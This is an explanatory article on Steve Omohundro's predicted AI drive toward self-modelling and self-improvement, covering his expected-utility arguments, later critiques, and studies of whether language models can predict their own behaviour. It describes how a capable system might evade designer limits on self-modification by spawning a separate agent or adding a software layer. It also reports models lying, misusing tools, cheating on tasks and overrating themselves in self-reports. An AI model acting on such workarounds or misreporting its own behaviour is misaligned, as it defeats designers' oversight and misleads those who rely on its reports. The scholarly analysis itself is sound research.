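# The predicted drive of AI systems to model and improve themselves

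## What Omohundro claimed in 2007 and 2008

In talks and papers in 2007 and 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the "basic AI drives", tendencies he expected in almost any capable artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues a goal, whatever the goal. As one of these drives, he predicted that such a system would build an accurate picture of its own workings and use it to rewrite its program and redesign its hardware, so as to reach its goal better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defended the wider idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. Under that name, it became a common premise in arguments that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm.

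Omohundro came to the subject from physics and programming. He earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, taught computer science at the University of Illinois, and designed StarLisp, a language for computers with many processors working in parallel, with Cliff Lasser. His *Scientific Contributions* also lists the three-dimensional graphics in the mathematics program Mathematica, the programming language Sather, and several techniques for making neural networks run faster on ordinary machines. According to his *Innovative Ideas for a Better World*, he now heads Beneficial AI Research, an AI safety organisation.

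In 2007 Omohundro was running a company called Self-Aware Systems. He said little in public about its product, but a lecture he gave at Stanford that October, published as *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), makes the ambition fairly clear. He began with disasters that software errors had caused: a $500 million rocket that blew up 40 seconds after takeoff, fatal radiation overdoses at a cancer institute in Panama, and the North American blackout of 2003. He then used a standard cost-estimating formula to work out that the average programmer produces about nine lines of working code a day. He concluded that people should not be writing software at all and that a program should do it instead. The program would take an exact statement of the problem, the probabilities of the cases that might come up, and a description of the hardware, and it would produce code that provably solves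 the problem and runs as fast as possible on average.

Omohundro used "self-improving system" to mean a program that applies this skill to itself. It has formal models of its own code, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the machine it runs on. It writes code, runs it and learns from observing the run. It can reason about possible changes to itself and can change any of its parts. Omohundro told the Stanford audience that no such system existed yet and that at least five groups were trying to build one.

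In 2007 there was nothing to observe, so the case for the drives rested on an argument from the economic theory of rational choice. This was still roughly true when Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to formalize the argument mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They called the existing arguments "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical".

### How the claim grew

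On September 9, 2007, Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a conference on the future of AI that drew about a thousand people. He also handed out a paper there, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), which he revised the following January. In both, he assumed that systems would improve themselves and considered how they would behave. This is hard to predict because someone who understands a program may no longer understand it after it has rewritten itself a few times. Omohundro argued that rewriting makes systems more alike, because a system that keeps removing its own flaws comes closer to the rational agent of economics textbooks. He claimed that such agents share four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He did not list self-improvement as a drive because he had assumed it from the start.

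In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro said that his discussion covers all AIs because any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself. He gave this point only one sentence, but it answered the objection that anyone alarmed by the four drives could simply decline to build self-improving systems, which hardly anyone was building in 2007.

Six weeks later, at Stanford on October 24, he used that sentence as a step in his argument. He imagined a listener thinking that all this concerned an odd technology pursued by a few small start-ups, and answered that "*any* AI will want to become self-improving", because improving itself makes everything it does later more effective. On November 4, at the Foresight Vision Weekend, a gathering of people interested in nanotechnology and AI, he made the same point but limited it to goal-driven systems that are advanced enough.

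Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) on November 30 and revised it in January 2008. IOS Press published it that February in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference (AGI is short for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's), and he presented it at the University of Memphis on March 3. The paper changes the order of the argument. It opens with the drives toward self-modelling and self-improvement, presented as a conclusion about goal-seeking systems in general. Omohundro derives the pressure toward economic rationality from these drives, then turns to the drives on the earlier list, leaving out creativity.

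On his website, Omohundro describes the second paper as a more intuitive version of the first, with some new aspects. But the second paper also makes a broader claim. In the Summit paper the drives belong to machines of a special type, while in the Memphis paper they belong to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". The LessWrong Wiki accordingly lists two sets of drives, one for self-improving AIs and one for any sufficiently advanced system. When Omohundro (2013) restated the theory in *Rational agents have universal drives*, he again gave four categories, with self-improvement fourth, where creativity had been.

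The reordering extended the argument to systems not designed to improve themselves, but it also made the 2008 paper depend heavily on the premise that ordinary goal-seeking programs tend to take up self-improvement. If they have no particular tendency to do so, the rest of the paper's argument applies only to systems deliberately built to improve themselves, which are the systems the 2007 paper started with.

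### A chess program and its goal

Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing machine, which he chose because it sounds harmless. It also serves to introduce the vocabulary.

In a Memphis lecture later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition covers any goal and any method of construction, including neural networks and theorem provers. An ordinary chess program barely meets it, since the program chooses only among legal moves. Omohundro had in mind a machine that chooses among all the things it could do in the world, which may include buying a chess book, copying itself to another computer or editing its own code.

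A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. Omohundro proposed that the chess machine's utility function be the total number of games it wins in a given future. Nothing else counts, so a future in which the machine wins 91 games and destroys the building scores higher than one in which it wins 90 and does no damage.

Outcomes are usually uncertain, and so a system also needs beliefs about what its actions will lead to. Omohundro stresses that the two are separate: the utility function holds what the system prefers, and a set of probabilities holds what it believes. Expected utility combines them. It is the average of the utility numbers over the possible outcomes of an action, with each number weighted by the probability of that outcome:

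EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability the system assigns to an outcome if it takes the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. A rational agent, in the sense economists adopted from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work of the 1940s, picks the action with the largest sum.

Suppose the chess machine has one night to play. If it plays without changing itself, it will certainly win 60 games. If it first spends some hours tuning the code that searches for good moves, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the tuning working, leaving time to win 90 games, and 0.2 to the tuning breaking something, so that it wins only 10. The expected utility of tuning is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74, which is more than 60, so the machine tunes. If it had put the chance of success at 0.5, the expected utility would have been 50,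 and it would have played without tuning.

Nobody gave this machine the goal of having faster code. That is an instrumental goal, one that a system pursues only because it helps reach another goal. Omohundro's own examples are more everyday. In 2013 he wrote that a chess robot would benefit from money for chess books and chess tutors, and would therefore try to get it.

### What a drive is, and what would stop it

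Omohundro uses the word "drives" for instrumental goals that help with nearly every task, unlike acquiring chess books, which would be of little use to a machine that proves theorems. His 2008 paper defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word is an analogy with human and animal drives, and it can mislead, especially because Omohundro often speaks of systems that "want" things and "feel" pressure. His argument requires only that the same sort of action has the higher expected utility across a wide range of goals, not that the systems have feelings.

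Omohundro explained the proviso about counteracting at the Summit, saying that a system need not follow a drive if its top-level goals contradict it, but that abstaining has an economic cost. Suppose the chess machine's designers subtract 1,000 points from the utility of any future in which it has altered its own code. Tuning now scores 74 − 1,000, so the machine plays on without tuning itself and gives up 14 expected wins.

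Omohundro was much more doubtful, though, that designers could prevent self-improvement in particular. In Memphis he considered ways they might try, such as withholding access to the machine code or giving the system a kind of revulsion at changing itself. He argued that a capable system would treat either obstacle as a problem to solve, for example by building a separate agent to do the forbidden computation, or by adding a new layer of software and changing that. He called trying to prevent self-improvement hopeless and advised his audience to accept that systems would improve themselves and to concentrate on making those systems behave well.

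The argument from workarounds is in some tension with the proviso. It is strong against a narrow penalty. If the designers penalise only edits to the machine's own code, the machine can put a better chess program on the computer next door without penalty. The argument is much weaker against a system whose utility function gives a low score to improved versions however they arise, because the workaround would score badly too. Omohundro did not discuss this case in the talk. Designers might not be able to specify such a preference without leaving a gap, but that would reflect the limits of their skill and would not make self-improvement unstoppable in principle.

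Omohundro stated the claim confidently but left its scope vague. At Stanford he applied it to any AI, and in Memphis to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", but he never said how much power is sufficient. He came closest when he remarked that a system with even a limited ability to predict the results of its actions would foresee its own later modifications. That is a low threshold, and it is not clear that he meant the same one elsewhere. The vagueness makes the claim harder to test, because a program that shows no tendency to improve itself might be a counterexample or might merely fall short of an unspecified threshold.

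### The claim in one sentence

In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro claims that goal-seeking systems have "drives to model their own operation and to improve themselves". By "drive" he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and he applies the claim to any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking AI system, whatever its design.

That prediction will come true of a real machine only if several conditions all hold, and the example of the chess machine choosing between 60 and 74 includes them.

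The machine tunes its code only because it compares whole futures by how many games it wins in each, and because changing itself is one of the options it compares. A program that just produces the next move, without considering its own future, makes no such comparison and so has no motive to tune its code.

The machine also needs self-knowledge to estimate how likely a change is to work, as with the figure of 0.8. It must know how its search code operates and what else depends on that code. If its model of itself is wrong, the calculation will be wrong too.

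A machine may have good reason to make its code faster, and an accurate model of that code, but still be unable to do so because it programs poorly or cannot write to its own files.

The result also depends on how much the machine could gain. The example assumed that a few hours of tuning could raise the night's total from 60 wins to 90. If the code is already close to the best that the hardware allows, successful tuning may raise the total only to 61. With the same risk of breaking something, the expected utility of tuning is then about 51, so the machine does better to leave itself alone and play chess.

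## Why a goal-seeking system would want to improve itself

Omohundro's argument that any AI would want to improve itself takes up four sentences near the end of the Stanford talk, and he repeated it in Memphis with a little more detail. Written out as steps, it runs:

1. The system chooses its actions by predicting how far each would advance its goals.
2. Changing its own software or hardware is one of the actions it can choose.
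3. A good change makes every later action more effective.
4. Such a change is therefore worth a great deal to the system, whatever its goals are, and the system will look for one.

Omohundro treated self-change as different from a system's other actions because it alters the system's entire future. If the system speeds up its algorithms or its learning in its field, it will "have better performance forever". He expected attempts to forbid such changes to fail.

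The four steps leave out the fact that even a change that is certain to work takes time the system could have spent on its goal. At Stanford, Omohundro called self-improvement "extremely valuable" for an AI, but its value depends on how long the AI has to benefit from it.

### How long a future the system needs

Suppose a chess program has T games left to play and wins a share p of them. It can stop to study, which uses up the time of c games and raises its share of wins to q. Without study it can expect Tp wins. With study it plays only T − c games but wins the larger share, so it can expect (T − c)q. Study pays when

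(T − c)q > Tp, that is, when T > cq / (q − p)

Suppose a program wins half its games, but could skip 100 games to study and then win 60% of the rest. Studying increases its total wins only if it has time for more than 100 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 600 games, including the 100 it skips.

| Games left | Expected wins without study | Expected wins with study |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 150 | 120 |
| 600 | 300 | 300 |
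| 1,000 | 500 | 540 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,940 |

If the owner is going to delete the program after 300 games, the program has no motive to study, even though studying would make it better at every later game. For this program, step 3 is true and step 4 is false.

The break-even point depends on how large and how certain the gain is. If study raises the share of wins only to 0.51, the program needs more than 5,100 games to come out ahead. If there is an even chance that the study will achieve nothing, it needs more than 1,100. A program may also value early wins more than late ones. If it can play forever but counts each game as worth 0.2 per cent less than the one before, putting off all its wins by 100 games cuts their total value to about 82 per cent. Winning a fifth more often raises that only to about 98 per cent, so the program does better to start playing at once.

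Software has some advantages here. A program that runs as many copies can do the study once and use the result in all of them. Some changes also take very little time, and one that takes as long as a single game, with the same gain, makes up for that time after six games.

Omohundro's own economic analysis includes the same limit. Earlier in the Stanford talk, he considered a system that has to divide its resources between running its code and thinking about how to run it better. He argued that the system would not have to think endlessly about how much to think, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than more thought about how to act. His "Resource Balance Principle" states that a rational system divides its resources so that a small increase would bring the same gain in any use.

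By this principle, the chess program should study until another hour of study would bring no more wins than another hour of play. Suppose it has time for 1,000 games and takes a first course of study, which uses the time of 100 games. A second course of the same length would raise its share of games won from 0.6 to 0.65. That would increase its total wins only if it had time for more than 1,300 games, and it has time for 900, so it stops studying. On this reasoning, the right amount of self-improvement depends on a system's goal and circumstances, and may be zero. The "tremendous pressure" that Omohundro described exists for systems that have a long future and can make changes that take few resources relative to their benefit.

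### Systems that never consider the option

The drawbacks of self-change matter only if the system has changing itself among its options. Jan Broersen, a researcher at Utrecht University, criticized this part of the argument in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, published in December 2018 on the blog of the Responsible Intelligent Systems project.

Broersen wrote that every AI built up to then was an algorithm exploring a search space, a set of possibilities defined by its designers. For a chess program, that space is the game of chess. He doubted that such a program has goals at all, since the goals belong to the people who wrote it, but he accepted talk of a program's goals because it is convenient for designers. His main point was that any goal we ascribe to the program has meaning only inside its search space. Getting a faster computer is not a move in chess, so the program will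 never arrive at that plan, however much computing power it has.

Broersen expected the reply that designers could widen the search space, but he thought it begged the question. If people give a chess program actions in the outside world, of course it may find the strategies that Omohundro describes. He compared this to teaching chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, where nobody should be surprised if it kills its opponent.

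The best chess programs beat every human player and have a very simple goal, yet they show no sign of a drive to improve themselves. They search through future board positions and cannot represent anything else, including their own code. Great skill at pursuing a goal is therefore not enough to produce the drive. The system must also be general enough to represent itself as something it could change. Omohundro's phrase "sufficiently powerful" must refer to this kind of generality, which extra computing speed does not provide.

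The charge of begging the question is less convincing. Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system already included a wide choice of actions in the world, so he was arguing about what would follow if someone built such a system. That matters if people do build them, and they have good reason to. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that a language model is not much of an agent by itself, but that developers embed such models in larger systems that take an objective from a user, plan how to reach it and carry out the plan, adjusting as results come in. These systems may be worth enormous sums because they can replace human labour. In Broersen's terms, developers are deliberately widening the search space, which may well include an agent's own software if the agent can write and run programs. Whether agents make any use of this has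 to be tested by experiment.

### Improvements that are not worth having

More intelligence is not always a "good" change in the sense of step 3. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) expected "cognitive enhancement" to be an instrumental goal for many kinds of agent because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions. Under a separate category, better technology, he added that a software agent might value more efficient algorithms that let its mind run faster on the same hardware. He then listed exceptions.

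An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge and intelligence of its own, which take time and effort to acquire and then use memory and processing. An agent may also have a goal that involves staying ignorant of something, or it may do better in dealing with others if they know it is ignorant. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then digests part of its own brain, since it no longer needs to process much information.

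Bostrom also disagreed with Omohundro about removing flaws. Omohundro described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore keeps driving in circles and wasting petrol. Other agents can exploit such inconsistencies, for instance by offering a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove all such weaknesses, including those nobody was exploiting yet, as long as this did not take too many resources. Bostrom thought that it often would not be worth the resources. An agent that does not expect to meet a cunning bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

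At the other extreme, Bostrom described a special case in which an agent would benefit enormously from enhancement. Its goals have no natural upper limit, and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, which might let it shape the whole future to its liking. In the terms of the chess example, T is astronomically large and q is far above p.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that something would be valuable to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, and improving its own mind first would only delay the delivery.

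Some people answer that a superintelligence could improve itself with almost no drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so calling the drawbacks small assumes something about its desires, which we are supposed to know nothing about. This seems too strong. The time a rewrite takes does not depend on the agent's desires, and a system that can finish one in seconds has less reason to skip it than a system that needs a month. Gallow's reply does hold for an agent that dislikes being changed, because that drawback remains however fast the rewrite is.

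### Could have the drive, or very probably would

These exceptions leave room for two readings of Omohundro. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguished them in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which examined five well-known predictions about AI, including his. The weak claim is that an AI of no special design could end up with the drives, and the strong claim is that it very probably would.

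Armstrong and colleagues thought the weak claim was nearly certain. Each step that Omohundro describes makes the AI better at reaching its goal, so the AI can take all of them without departing from its original programming. Only unusual or specially tailored goals would safely rule these steps out. The LessWrong Wiki gives two examples, using as few resources as possible and being as unintelligent as possible. The strong claim, however, needs assumptions that Omohundro had not defended, and Armstrong and colleagues used the example of humans to make those assumptions explicit.

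Bostrom and Armstrong had both argued elsewhere that an AI could have any motivation that a human can have. If so, and if nearly every goal-seeking system has a drive to improve itself, people should have that drive too. Omohundro thought they do. In Memphis he called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and mentioned that the human self-improvement industry was worth $8 billion. Armstrong and colleagues answered that if people who buy self-improvement books count as evidence for the thesis, people who don't want to improve themselves should count as evidence against it. Many people make little effort to become more rational, and some give up mental ability for other pleasures. A few object on principle. Their paper cites the Puritan preacher John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made a person more fit "to act for Satan".

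The strong claim therefore holds only if AIs would have different motivations from much of humanity, or if ordinary people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. Armstrong and colleagues found this plausible but saw no real evidence for it in Omohundro's paper.

Humans are an imperfect test of the argument, though, because they can make so few of the changes it describes. As Omohundro said at Stanford, people can change some things about themselves, but not everything they would like. Human study is slow and often brings only modest gains, and a human life is short. Bostrom gives a similar explanation for our lack of interest in improving ourselves. Much of what we could learn is irrelevant to our goals, and we can often rely on someone else's skill. A person who never takes a course in logic may have correctly judged that the benefit wouldn't justify the time.

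If, as this defence holds, people pass up self-improvement because it is not worthwhile for them, then an AI will also pass it up when it is not worthwhile. The strong claim then depends on how much future systems must give up to change themselves and how long they will have to benefit, and neither can be inferred from the fact that they pursue goals.

Like Bostrom, Armstrong and colleagues doubted that an AI would remove every inconsistency. People buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but they do not usually lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. An AI that limited its losses equally well would feel only weak pressure to become perfectly rational. The pressure would be stronger in a fiercely competitive environment, and it might vanish where a group of agents had agreed to give up some individual rationality to stay united.

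They still thought the argument would be useful if the strong claim were false. Economists draw supply and demand curves for simplified people, and Omohundro can be read as describing simplified artificial agents. A designer can then explain how and why a particular system would differ from that model, and use the explanation to judge whether the system is safer than the model. For example, a system might not try to improve itself because it stops after an hour or cannot represent its own code.

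Armstrong and colleagues also mention, as informal evidence, that critics had kept proposing easy ways around the argument and defenders had found a flaw in each. They did not treat this as proof, and it counts for less now because philosophers have since used decision theory to examine the argument and found real gaps.

### What the mathematics derives

Formal work on instrumental convergence has dealt mostly with resources and power. Bostrom's case for cognitive enhancement is informal. Tarsney derives a motive for self-improvement under idealised conditions, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not, and neither does Gallow.

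Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that acts on a universe made up of separate regions. They prove that if the agent can collect resources from a region without any lasting loss, and those resources would let it do better elsewhere, it will take them even if it does not care about that region. This supports Omohundro's argument about resources. They admit that their model is awkward for studying what they call "intelligence enhancement", because the agent stands outside the world it acts on and always picks the best strategy open to it, so it has no reasoning left to improve. They could imitate an upgrade by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it had gathered certain resources, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc". They suggest that an incentive to become more rational may apply only to agents with limited powers of reasoning, which they leave to future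 work.

The difficulty goes beyond their model. Expected utility theory in its usual form assumes a reasoner that makes no mistakes, so it does not describe the fallible reasoners that have a drive to improve themselves.

Gallow assumes we know nothing about what an agent, Sia, wants. He gives each way the world could go a random number for how much she desires it. The numbers are independent of one another, and each has the same average and is as likely to fall above it as below it. He proves that, for any two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. So if her only choice is whether to upgrade herself, she is as likely to prefer upgrading as not.

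With three or more options the odds can differ. An action that is certain to lead to one world simply scores that world's number, which may be very high or very low. An action that could lead to many worlds scores an average of many numbers, and averages tend to end up near the middle. If Gallow draws the numbers from a normal distribution, the bell curve of statistics, the spread of an action's possible scores is proportional to

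√(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the action leads to world W. This comes to 1 for an action with a certain result and to 0.5 for one that leads to any of four worlds with equal probability. The wider the spread, the better the chance that the action comes out on top (and also that it comes out at the bottom). Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An upgrade seems to leave more to chance, because she cannot know what she will choose once her mind has changed. So far as this bias bears on self-improvement, it works slightly against it.

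When Sia makes several decisions in a row, Gallow finds that she also tends to favour choices that keep her desires as they are, at least in many simple cases, and choices that could lead to more choices later. He does not conclude from her preference for more choices that she would improve herself, even though a more capable system can do more things, and he shows why such inferences are risky. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, this preference makes her much more likely to play roulette.

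In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow said that critics should object to how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires, and he asked which distribution they would use instead. The obvious target is his independence assumption, under which knowing how much Sia wants 90 wins with rewritten code would not help us predict how much she wants 90 wins with the old code. Omohundro's chess machine, by contrast, values only wins, so tuning its code is purely a means to winning. Gallow would say that assuming such a goal means assuming something about a mind we know nothing about.

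Tarsney also gives his agent random goals, but they concern only final outcomes, and different routes can lead to the same outcome. He compares the positions an agent could be in by the "lotteries" each makes available. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, because some agents will want one of the extra lotteries and no agent can do worse by having them.

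Tarsney treats cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information when it lets an agent get more out of the evidence it already has. Suppose the chess machine must choose between two openings, and it expects to win 55 per cent of the time with A and 50 per cent with B. Deeper analysis is equally likely to show that A wins 70 per cent of the time and B 30, or that A wins 40 per cent and B 70. After the analysis, the machine can play the better opening and win 70 per cent of the time. If the analysis takes no time or other resources, it cannot lower the machine's expected chance of winning, because the machine can always ignore it and play A. A closely related theorem by the statistician I. J. Good states that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.

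The derivation applies only when the improvement is free. This excludes the chess program with 300 games left, which would have to give up 100 games to study. Tarsney shows that an agent may accept some loss or risk to reach a stronger position, but how much depends on its goals. He also assumes the agent is certain that its goals will not change and that it will keep maximising expected utility. Self-modification puts both at risk, because a change might damage the goal itself. A rational agent may not guard against this, since Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

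Tarsney and Gallow reach different but compatible conclusions because they model outcomes differently. Gallow's worlds include a record of what his agent, Sia, chose, so upgrading herself rules out every future in which she did not. In Tarsney's model, an agent can upgrade itself and still be able to reach every outcome it could reach before. Gallow's model better fits a system that cares how it gets its results, and Tarsney's better fits one that cares only about the results.

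Tarsney also proves that his approach cannot always predict what an agent will do. The situation in his proof is like a choice between two upgrades, with four possible outcomes. The first upgrade lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with three of the outcomes and hates the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first upgrade and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Predicting which upgrade an unknown agent would choose therefore requires knowing something about the goals it is likely to have.

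Most real choices involve trade-offs like this, including giving up present wins for later skill. Tarsney expects the prediction to be more reliable for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes, because nearly every goal would then favour taking that chance. This is close to the special case in which Bostrom considered cognitive enhancement most valuable, but far from the situation of a chess program with 300 games left.

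## Why it would study itself, and what models know about themselves

The chess machine needs a model of its own code to judge whether tuning is worth the risk. Omohundro argued that this need would drive almost every system to model itself carefully before it changed anything.

His reason was that a bad self-change lasts as long as a good one. He was most concerned about edits that subtly change the system's goals. For example, if a chess machine tried to speed up its search and accidentally made itself prefer long games to wins, it would play badly by its original standards for the rest of its existence.

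In the earlier example, tuning had a 0.8 chance of working and gave an expected 74 wins, against 60 without it. If the machine had a self-model good enough to tell beforehand whether this change would break something, it would tune only when the change was safe, and it could expect 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 wins. The self-model is worth 10 wins, so the machine should acquire it if the study takes up less than about 10 wins' worth of play. At even odds, the machine would not tune without a self-model and would win 60, but with one it could expect 75. The case is stronger for a permanent change, because the benefit recurs every night and the study takes time only once.

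This is Good's theorem about free information, applied to information about oneself. It also shows that Omohundro's drive toward self-knowledge depends largely on the drive toward self-improvement, because a program that will never change itself has much less use for a model of its own code.

Omohundro's second reason for self-study concerns goals. The designers of an early system may leave its goals implicit in an algorithm. If the system can foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves, it has a reason to state its goals clearly so that those versions keep serving them. He imagined a chess player that also plays checkers. It must somehow weigh one game against the other, and a successor may not preserve that balance if it is only implicit in the old code. But if the system misinterprets its own behavior when it writes the goal down, the written goal will differ from the one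 it had been following.

### What the self-model was to contain

Each part of the self-model that Omohundro described at Stanford has its own use. The program and the programming language together determine what an edited line of code would do. The logic the system reasons in lets it prove that the new code is correct, although there are limits to what a system can prove about itself.

The system's models of its hardware and its own past runs are less exact. Omohundro pointed out that a system must know precisely what each machine instruction does, but it can use machine learning to estimate how fast the machine runs, for example how well its cache (a small, fast memory) works on average. It can learn in the same way how its algorithms perform and which problems it usually has to solve.

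A program like this would have three kinds of self-knowledge. It could read its own code, use the code to predict its behaviour, and report its internal states by looking up values in memory. But a system can have some of one kind and almost none of another, as today's language models do.

### Reading the code

A language model is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train further to act as an assistant. An agent built on such a model consists of the model itself and a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools around the model. A model that can program can read the scaffold as well as a human engineer can, and some agents already edit theirs.

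The other part is the weights, the numbers inside the network that hold what it has learned. One version of the open model OLMo 3 has 32 billion of them. The model processes each piece of text through 64 layers, and at each layer it represents that piece as a list of 5,120 numbers, called activations. The activations change with the text, while the weights stay fixed. Rules of grammar and tendencies such as flattery are not written out anywhere in the weights.

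*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, contrasts language models with older rule-based AI, which could display the rule it had just executed. A language model has no such rule to display. Researchers have traced some small mechanisms inside models by experiment, but they cannot read a whole network as they would a program.

A language model's weights shape how it processes text, but they are not part of the text it processes. An agent that opened the file containing its own weights would face the same billions of numbers as a human researcher. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) draws a comparison with "reflection" in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Omohundro's self-improving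 system is reflective by design. A language model uses its activations, but it is much harder to establish whether it also represents them as states of its own.

For now, then, a language model cannot work out what a change to itself will do by inspecting the part it is about to change, the method Omohundro had in mind. It would have to make the change on a copy and test the result.

### Predicting its own behaviour

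A system that cannot read its code might still know how it tends to behave. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model knows things about itself that an outsider with the same evidence does not. The researchers asked models how they would respond to a hypothetical prompt, such as what the second character of their answer would be, or whether they would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers then ran the actual prompt to check the predictions.

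In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same examples. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Extra data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

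Another experiment by Binder and colleagues is closer to the situation Omohundro described. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from another model, which also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Without new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so its self-knowledge had partly updated.

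Before the special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Even after it, they could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of a response. Llama was 74.5 per cent accurate at predicting whether it would give in when a user challenged its answer, but GPT-4o was 76.5 per cent accurate at predicting this about Llama. Binder and colleagues suggested that a model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked about. This would explain the failures on long answers, because a model probably cannot simulate a whole story before writing its first word.

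Others doubted that the advantage comes from looking inward. A model may predict itself better than another model can simply because the two differ in their training and habits. Song and colleagues (2025) accounted for such differences in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models for judgments about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of another model with nearly identical knowledge.

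Newer results conflict. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) tested models on a benchmark designed to separate self-modelling from inference that an outsider could make, and concluded that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated a comparison like Binder's with two models of about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself.

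The broadest test had even less encouraging results. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and cheating on tasks. They measured how often each model did these things in different conditions, then asked it to predict those rates. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and behaviour, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

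| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", shown the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the same questions | 0.35 |
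| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and less well than other models' answers about themselves. On some evaluations the models behave so alike that there is almost nothing individual to predict, but on others most of the reliable variation is specific to each model, and the self-reports still missed it. Frontier models did not clearly do better than smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

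When a model answered differently about itself than about a generic agent, it rated itself more favorably. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that fits much of the conflicting evidence. When a model answers a single prompt, its activations contain what determines that answer, so training may be able to connect a report to them. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model lies across hundreds of situations. A system deciding whether to edit itself mostly needs to know about its behavior across many situations. The chess machine, for example, has to know how often it wins, not just its next move.

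A model could get such knowledge from records of its own runs, which Omohundro included in a system's self-model. But the table suggests that any competent reader of the records would do at least as well. When Blandfort and Pawar trained a model on its own records, the training also changed the behaviour that the model was learning to predict, so the model partly described how it used to behave. Omohundro expected a system to study itself before changing itself, but a language model that learns about itself by training changes in the process.

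### Reporting internal states

The last kind of self-knowledge is the hardest to test, because models learn from human writing how people talk about their thoughts and can imitate this without examining their own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state, so he knew what a correct report would be.

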